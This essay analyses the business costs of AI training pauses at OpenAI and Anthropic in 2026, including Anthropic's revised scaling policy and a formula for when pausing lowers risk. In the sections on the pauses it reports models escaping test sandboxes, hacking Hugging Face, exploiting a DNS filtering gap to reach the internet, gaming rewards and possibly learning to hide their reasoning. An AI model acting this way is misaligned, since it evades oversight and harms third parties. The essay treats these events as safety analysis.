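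Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.72 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second, despite the risk that it would give up sales and let competitors catch up. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April to 34.4 percent, passing OpenAI's share for the first time.

Other things were changing at the same time. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed the growth to demand for Claude's programming abilities, and partly to Mythos itself, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems. Mythos therefore advertised the company even though access to it was restricted. Anthropic was also short of compute, so it might not have been able to serve Mythos to everyone who wanted it.

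The release shows that a leading company can hold back a model for two months and still grow very fast. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, so the release doesn't show that the decision cost nothing. A company that was already behind would have had weaker models to sell in the meantime.

A second interruption soon followed, this time against Anthropic's wishes. In mid-June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Customers lost access to the company's best models for more than two weeks, just after they had started using them.

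Anthropic's share of businesses still rose by 1.4 percentage points that month, to 42.4 percent, while OpenAI's was almost unchanged, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Customers could fall back on older Claude models, and many probably expected the ban to end soon. But Ramp counts businesses that pay, so its data would miss a business that kept its Anthropic account but sent most of its work to OpenAI for two weeks.

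### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Many large American companies do some work for the military, so the label threatened far more than one contract. Anintent cites a warning from Fortune that the outcome of the resulting lawsuit could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue.

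Anthropic's total revenue does not show a loss on that scale. Particle News reports that the Pentagon ended contracts, but that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, or a similar estimate) rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by late May. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives a figure of $65 billion for August. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation.

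The surge in demand for programming tools could easily have hidden the loss of some defence customers. Ramp's data would not show such a loss, because Ramp's customers are mostly start-ups and technology companies. The publicity may also have attracted customers who admired Anthropic's position, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that a company can defend a principle against a very powerful customer and continue to thrive. But it provides little evidence about what happens to a company that falls behind. The Pentagon objected to the terms on which Anthropic sold its models, and everyone else could still buy the same models. A long pause would eventually leave every customer with a worse product than a rival could offer.

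### The retreat on data retention

In the third case, Anthropic gave way. Some businesses have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer deletes their requests and the model's answers after processing them. From 9 June, Anthropic required these customers to let it keep this data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or a similarly capable model. The change excluded consumers because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

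The rule had a safety purpose. An attacker can split a hacking operation into many harmless-looking requests across several accounts, so Anthropic needs to compare requests over time to detect it. Anthropic had seen criminals steal business customers' login details and use them for such attacks.

The customers thought to be at risk were banks, hospitals, law firms and others that could not let a supplier keep confidential data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that these organisations had been unable to adopt the models. Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5, although it was selling the model to its customers. Then on 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a safety system that would let eligible API customers keep zero data retention, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise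 Concerns*.

A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the data on their own cloud systems. The company confirmed this when it launched Fable 5.1 in early September. OpenAI's announcement cannot be the only cause of the change, because Reuters' source said that Anthropic had been working on it for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce.

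Anthropic's revenue kept growing while the retention rule was in force, but it grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts account for about $600 million of the $1.44 billion difference. Even if the retention rule caused all of the remaining $840 million, it would have reduced the quarter's revenue by only about 5 percent. It probably caused much less, since Fable 5 was expensive, many businesses were choosing cheaper models and some engineers were on holiday in August. The calculation assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have added as much revenue as in the second quarter.

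How much safety Anthropic gave up is also debatable. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) lists the reversal among safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. Shaya Zarkesh had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months earlier. But the new system keeps most of the original protection. Automated monitoring still looks for patterns across data kept for a period, but the data is stored in the customer's own cloud account and the customer's staff investigate any warnings. This arrangement is weaker when the customer is careless or is itself the problem. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready, which left a gap of weeks or months.

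Customers disliked other safeguards besides the retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers complained that the models refused too many requests.

Customers care about safety, but they have their own definition of it. In Menlo's 2024 survey, businesses' most common reason for moving to a new model was security and safety, at 46 percent, just ahead of price and performance. For a bank, security includes keeping its data away from its suppliers, so Anthropic's safety monitoring was hard to accept.

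This is the clearest case of customers making a developer loosen a safety measure. The measure stopped some customers from using the product at all, and a competitor was about to offer a way around it. Neither is true of a training pause at first, so customers are unlikely to push for it to end until the next model is late.

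## What followed when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026

Customers have little reason to leave in the first weeks of a training pause, but staff and investors can react the day they hear about it. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training in 2026. Neither is known to have had a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023. But the pauses were short and partial, and both companies were unusually well placed to pause.

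The pauses affected pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding.

| Company and dates | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some research jobs from July; RL on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, for longer | Its models had broken into another company, and a new model seemed dangerously good at hacking |
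| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL for several weeks, and some hacking tests | Its models had got into real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its newest models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Stricter standards, with no incident behind them |

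### OpenAI's first pause

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the models were looking for material to help them complete the test.

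By 7 August OpenAI was also worried that Astra, another unreleased model, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, as Deutscher explains in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had promised to pause development of any model that reached that level. The company had never before paused development over safety.

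Reports differ on when the pause happened. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July, while ABC News wrote on 18 August as if it were about to start. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account, describes two halts. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. OpenAI gave no dates for those two weeks but described them in the past tense, so they were probably over by 18 August.

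OpenAI's slowdown went further than the phrase "two-week pause" suggests. On 18 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold with no announced starting date, as were many jobs involving Astra or hacking. The company had also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it. With a fixed supply of compute, a 60-day job made up entirely of monitored work would take 72 days. Deutscher suggests that OpenAI might eventually have to raise its prices to pay for the monitoring. The monitoring continued after the pause, so part of the slowdown was permanent.

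OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the model went on sale less than four weeks later, in early September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the original timing was unclear, so OpenAI could have lost anywhere from no sales to about four weeks of sales. After the release, demand was so strong that OpenAI had to turn away some new subscribers.

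Most of Astra's training had presumably taken place before August, so the lost weeks would affect later models more than this one. Astra's success therefore does not show that the pause did no harm.

Researchers seem to have accepted the pause, and some probably wanted it. Dan Shipper, who runs the start-up Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that there was "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem looked more widespread than researchers had first thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped present the new measures to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He had resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023, so his support for the pause probably mattered to colleagues.

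Some people resigned in this period, and Siddiqui lists their resignations, along with public warnings from former researchers, among the events that came before Altman's turn towards caution. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival developers might join. If the resignations influenced him, they pushed him towards slowing down further.

No capabilities researcher is known to have left because training had stopped, but such departures would be easy to miss. A company with 2,000 researchers and engineers that normally loses 9 percent of them a year loses 15 a month. If a pause doubled that rate for a month, 15 more people would leave. Outsiders would probably hear about these departures only if someone famous left, or months later from firms that track careers.

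Investors' reactions are even harder to see, because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. No cancelled funding round or tender offer seems to have been reported.

### Anthropic's pauses in spring and summer

Anthropic at first said that it did not need to follow OpenAI with a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and it cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a split between the two companies.

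On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. It had reported on 30 July that its models had got into real computer systems in three incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning on unreleased models in the higher-risk simulated environments where models practise tasks. It also suspended outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

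Anthropic's RL pause lasted "several weeks". Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending human review or better monitoring. All of this happened within about a month. If "several" means at least three, the pause was probably still under way on 18 August, when OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic's earlier statement could still be accurate, because the company had stopped only part of its training. But outsiders could not have known that the two leading companies were slowing down at the same time.

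OpenAI's rules required it to pause at the "Critical" level. Anthropic had removed a comparable promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, according to Axios, so its August pause was voluntary.

Anthropic had also made a larger change earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move began in early April, after Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than it could improve its defences. Some later accounts mistakenly treated the move as a response to the summer's incidents.

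Researchers moved from pretraining and RL to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict security targets before it could return to its normal work. Most had done so by early summer.

In April Anthropic also froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as rewarding cheating, and restored them only after fixing them. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards.

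The spring measures have had the longest time to show results. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, even though its product teams were building few new features. It also remained the most common destination for researchers leaving Google DeepMind in the year to August. A fast-growing company can therefore move about 150 engineers off product work for a few months without obvious harm. But Mythos was attracting great attention and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so new features probably mattered less than usual.

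Secrecy may also have helped, because the transfers and the freeze seem to have become public only on 31 August, so customers and investors could not react to them in the spring. Slowing down quietly avoids alarming customers and investors, but it also prevents rivals from following the example.

The effects of the August disclosure are harder to separate from those of other events. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, and it sold shares above the expected price in November. However, its existing models stayed on sale during the pause, and investors may have cared far more about growth than about the pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described two companies competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable model.

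### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes how an agent with a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. The company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones.

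OpenAI nevertheless stopped training, testing and tool-using work with its newest models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the API continued as usual. The pause began on 20 September, the day of the DNS escape, but the company did not announce it until 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. AP's coverage therefore linked the pause to those incidents.

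OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one with more measures to correct the model's behaviour. This made the pause more expensive than an 11-day delay alone, because the company would have to pay for compute again to redo the training.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for about 25 days in the ten weeks to 1 October, including two weeks of RL in the summer and 11 days in September. The full loss was larger because the biggest RL run had been on hold for longer and some jobs had restarted only under tighter rules.

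On 28 September OpenAI said it was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

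Some researchers seem to have prompted the delay, although they might be expected to resent holding back a model they had already built. It is unclear how many raised concerns, or whether they worked on capabilities or safety. Their concerns suggest that delaying a model need not set a company against its researchers if they have seen the problem for themselves.

No wave of departures or failed funding round is known to have followed this pause either. Businesses could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so they had little reason to leave. Musk's SpaceXAI, which is not known to have paused, won more of Ramp's business customers in October. But Ramp's data do not show why those businesses signed up, and many may have kept paying OpenAI too.

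The pause led to stricter rules for later training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by November OpenAI was training its most advanced models without an internet connection and had built a system to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

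OpenAI also said that it expected to "hit pause" again. Staff and investors who expect occasional pauses may be less alarmed by the next one. But frequent pauses may lead them to expect slower growth, and the value of employees' shares could fall even if each pause is short.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and better alignment (behaviour closer to what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. The aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

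In the preceding months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of people, mainly from its teams for RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

The November transfers are a harder test of staff loyalty than those in April. The engineers who moved in April came mostly from product teams and could expect to return once they had met their targets. Many of those moving in November were capabilities staff, and at least the first group had no return date. It is not known whether they will stay. Some may have asked to move, and others may have preferred safety work at Anthropic to starting again elsewhere.

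Under the third measure, which Lotz describes, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to improve later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models significantly more powerful than their predecessors, to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

The two-week wait delays research only slightly if each new model is a modest improvement. If researchers work 20 percent faster with the new model than with the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days of progress. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 7 days in a two-week wait and 45 days in a 90-day wait. Anthropic could still sell the model in the meantime, so the wait need not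 reduce its revenue at first.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November and were up 15.86 percent by the close, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent. Anthropic's closing price of $106.45 was its highest since listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

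The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors liked the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and Reuters reported on the Monday that it was planning an announcement about it. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes the rise mainly to this. The shares had also gained almost 11 percent on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared. They were recovering from a fall to $73.85 earlier that week, during a general sell-off of technology shares.

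Investors may already have known about Anthropic's pause before 30 November. Anthropic had told them in its listing documents that it had delayed training a model by more than a month to protect it from theft. This was probably the same pause, because the reasons match. If so, anyone who had read the documents learned little from the news except the pause's minimum length.

The rise was also large enough to hide a loss caused by the delay. At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, so a gain of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion to its value in one day. By the earlier calculation, a simple six-week delay would cost a company 1.7 percent of its value, which for Anthropic would have been about $28 billion. The delay could have lowered the company's value by that much and the shares could still have ended the day far higher for other reasons.

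The share price shows that the delay caused no panic. By 3 December the shares had reached another record, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), which expected the company's coming inclusion in the Nasdaq 100 index to support the price further. Funds that track the index have to buy shares of every company in it, regardless of their managers' views on a training delay.

The most visible pressure on Anthropic came from people who wanted it to slow down more. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. The delay might help Anthropic keep others like them, although some would probably consider six weeks too short.

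Some observers doubted that the pause was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. If so, Anthropic lost little from the delay, which is then poor evidence about a pause that interrupts work. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic also transferred staff who could otherwise have worked on its next model, which suggests that it was giving something up.

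### How a longer pause could differ

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped in August, which protected both companies. A capabilities researcher who left OpenAI that month because RL had stopped would have found that Anthropic had stopped some of its RL too. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were still possible employers, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most attractive, had temporarily become less so. The overlap also meant that neither company fell behind the other by the full length of its own pause. If one developer loses six weeks and its closest rival loses four, the gap between them changes by two weeks.

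Neither company deserves much credit for making the other slow down, though, because both had discovered similar failures in their own models within a few weeks of each other. Nolan quotes an AI commentator known as Roon, who suggested that the July employee statement, which both companies had endorsed, had played a part. But Anthropic first responded publicly to OpenAI's pause by saying that it did not need to pause itself. The episode is better evidence that a shared scare can slow several developers at once than that a developer can count on its rivals to follow its example.

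A pause could also let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but agrees with him that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. No rival in China or the United States is known to have sped up because of the pauses, but companies seldom announce such decisions.

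Staff could also see why training had stopped. In 2023, OpenAI's board would not explain its decision, but in the summer of 2026 the reason was in the news and involved the researchers' own systems. A pause based on a forecast or a secret test result would be harder to justify to staff. Anthropic's November delay is closer to such a case because no incident prompted it, but Amodei explained it in an essay of more than 4,000 words.

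Both companies also had more customers than they could easily serve. A developer with falling sales would have less use for the hardware that a pause freed up and less money to keep its staff.

The main risk to revenue comes when the next model is late, and none of the pauses has reached that point yet. The weeks OpenAI lost between July and October may delay models due months later. Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model until January at the earliest, so any customers it loses to the delay will probably leave later in 2027.

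Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability also matters to staff. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would show how investors and the newly transferred researchers react when a six-week pause has no certain end.

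## When lost staff and money would make a pause counterproductive

A company can lose staff and money in a pause without making the world less safe. The effect on overall risk depends on how much staff and money it loses, who gains them, and what the pause achieves. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the danger of increasing overall risk was serious enough to drop its promise to pause alone.

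### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of model ability to a set of safeguards. If its models reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

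The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The next version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was firm. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had not presented it in conversations as depending on what competitors did.

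Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved tougher future ones into the industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund describe this as a change from a high standard that Anthropic could relax if competitors did less to a lower one that it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

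Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Only this second effect depends on the paused company losing resources, since a rival could set the pace even if the company kept all its staff and customers. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

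Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell when a model passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon, and longer studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND has described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it reached that level could wait for years, and would probably lose far more than OpenAI or Anthropic did in their pauses of a few weeks.

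Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development applies mainly when it is ahead. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

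The first of these promises expires when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and a pause uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and considers a lead of less than one month insignificant. It can pause for two months if its rivals continue at their usual speed. If researchers who leave Anthropic help those rivals work 25 percent faster, the promised pause would shrink to 1.6 months.

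Anthropic (2026) made clear in April that it is still free to pause when the policy does not require it. In July it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and it has since slowed its training twice. Pauses evidently still happen without the promise, but Anthropic now decides when and for how long.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old rule, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought it better to break a commitment openly now than silently later, though he regretted that Anthropic was giving up on hard limits. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that neither the old nor the new version could keep risks low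 on a voluntary basis.

But Williams and Freund also point out that the revision gave up the pause as a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Such a signal could have pushed governments and other companies to act. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and then carries on.

### When a pause lowers the risk

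A simple condition brings the two sides of Anthropic's argument together. A pause lowers the overall risk if

B > L × (t × h + k)

The risk here is the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points.

- B is the risk that the company removes by its own restraint.
- L is the share of its resources that it loses.
- t is the transfer share, the part of those losses that ends up with rival frontier developers.
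- h is the added risk if rivals gained all of the company's resources.
- k is the added risk if all of the company's safety work were lost.

Take invented numbers. The pause removes 2 points of risk, half of what the company loses goes to rivals, h is 10 and k is 4. If the company loses a fifth of its resources, the added risk is

0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 4) = 1.8

That is less than 2, so the pause helps. If the company loses half of its resources, the added risk is

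0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 4) = 4.5

and the pause does harm. The two sides balance when the company loses 2/9 of its resources, or about 22 percent.

The balance point changes a lot with the other numbers. It is a loss of 14 percent if everything the company loses goes to rivals, and 40 percent if only a tenth does. It is also 40 percent if half still goes to rivals but the company protects all of its safety work. A company that expects losses can therefore do a lot of good by protecting its safety teams from them.

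The length of a pause changes both sides of the condition. The first weeks of extra safety work probably achieve the most, because researchers start with the most urgent problems. Losses may grow slowly at first and then quickly, once the next model is late or enough staff have left to prompt others to leave. The table uses invented figures with that pattern and the same values of t, h and k.

| Length of pause | Risk removed (B) | Resources lost (L) | Risk added | Net reduction in risk |
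|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.5 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 15% | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 50% | 4.50 | −2.50 |

On these figures, a three-month pause is best, a six-month pause still helps, and a year-long pause does serious harm. So someone can support a three-month pause and oppose a year-long one without contradicting themselves. The real figures are unknown, and the best length could be much shorter or longer.

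### What the condition leaves out

The condition implies that a company that loses no staff or money should always pause, which is too favorable to pausing because the company could still lose its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's November delay illustrated this with rough numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet.

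Because the gap is 20 points, even a small change in the odds of who leads matters. In the example where the company loses a fifth of its resources, the pause lowers the overall risk by only 0.2 points. If it also makes a rival one percentage point more likely to take the lead, that adds 0.2 points (0.01 × 20) and cancels the benefit. This counts some of the harm twice, since a rival may take the lead partly because it gained the company's staff. The 60 percent was also only an illustration. If the gap were 5 points, the pause would have to make a rival four percentage points more likely to lead to cancel the benefit.

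Rivals may also change their behaviour, by slowing down too or by racing harder to take advantage. The condition assumes that they do neither.

Another simplification is to assume that each lost researcher or dollar does the same damage. A rival that already has more good researchers than its compute can support would gain little from hiring another hundred, but a few people who know how to run the largest training runs could matter much more.

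The value of h depends on which rival gains, and could even be negative if staff go to a more careful company. The value of k depends on how much safety work disappears, because a safety researcher who moves to METR or a rival may continue the same research. One commenter on a fictional account of an indefinite pause at Anthropic expected the company's safety research to collapse because it couldn't pay for compute. The account's author replied that studying existing models probably costs far less than training new ones.

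B depends on what the company does with the time. Amodei thinks the pauses people proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the same pause is worth much more now than in 2023.

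### The case for a pause by Anthropic alone

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the company did not pause alone, because it feared less cautious developers would overtake it. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

A forum post in response argued that Anthropic should pause anyway. Under its proposal, the company would stop all capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders check that it was doing so. The company would also state publicly that developers might accidentally create an AI they could not control, and ask its rivals to join the pause.

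The post mainly argued that a pause would change what other people did. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute, which the post's author had not thought likely before. A full pause would send a stronger signal and put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had both said roughly that they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers might not join, but they could not catch up much in three months. The author also thought investors might forgive a pause, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon seemed to have helped its business.

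One commenter replied that anyone could have predicted the Pentagon dispute would not reduce Anthropic's revenue, but that it was harder to see how the company could stop improving its models without losing revenue. This is a good objection, because the dispute did not make Anthropic's models worse than its rivals'.

Another commenter called a unilateral pause a "one-time-only irreversible move" with very little chance of leading to a global pause. If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, it will lose part of its lead. Rivals will also have learned that they can wait for it to resume, so a second appeal would probably be less persuasive.

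Later events count against part of this objection. OpenAI paused twice within about ten weeks, and Anthropic slowed down in both August and November, so companies can repeat short, partial pauses. But neither company stopped all its capabilities work, which is what the forum post proposed, so a dramatic announcement may still work only once.

The chance that others will follow can decide the matter. In the example where the company loses half its resources, the pause adds 2.5 points of risk overall. Suppose that the risk would fall by 10 points if the other leading developers joined. The pause is then worth trying if they are more than 25 percent likely to do so:

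2.5 / 10 = 0.25

The real threshold would be somewhat lower, because the company would also lose less if its rivals paused too. If it stands to lose only a fifth of its resources, it can justify the pause even if none of its rivals pause.

The forum post also defends the proposal on the grounds that the world gains nothing from Anthropic staying ahead. If making AI safe is easy, the post argues, any leading company will manage it, since none of them wants to lose control of its own AI. If it is extremely hard, it makes no difference which company fails. This is right at the two extremes, but in the wide range between them a careful company would succeed and a careless one would fail, and Amodei's whole strategy depends on the difficulty falling in that range.

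Evidence could make rivals more likely to follow. Commenters on the fictional pause objected that Anthropic's leaders in the story were vague about why they were stopping, much as OpenAI's board had been vague in 2023. One thought a real pause would need specific findings that frightened experts at other companies. Another suggested that Anthropic should first use its lead to try every available fix, then have outside evaluators confirm the problem, show the results to its rivals and ask Congress to make everyone stop. This would take longer than announcing a pause, but Anthropic would know more about whether anyone would join before pausing.

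### The belief that the best company must stay ahead

Shaya Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues at Anthropic points to a problem with having a developer's own staff estimate these numbers. If Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. Every safety decision that would set the company back then has to be worth the risk of letting competitors get ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for such decisions.

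According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh counts the promise to pause among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

In the condition, this belief raises h. Suppose that the true value is 10 and the company would lose a fifth of its resources, so the pause adds 1.8 points of risk and removes 2. If the company's leaders believe that h is 14, they will calculate

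0.2 × (0.5 × 14 + 4) = 2.2

and reject a pause that would have helped. OpenAI's leaders could make the same mistake about Anthropic. Each company would then carry on because it distrusted the other, even if both wanted to slow down.

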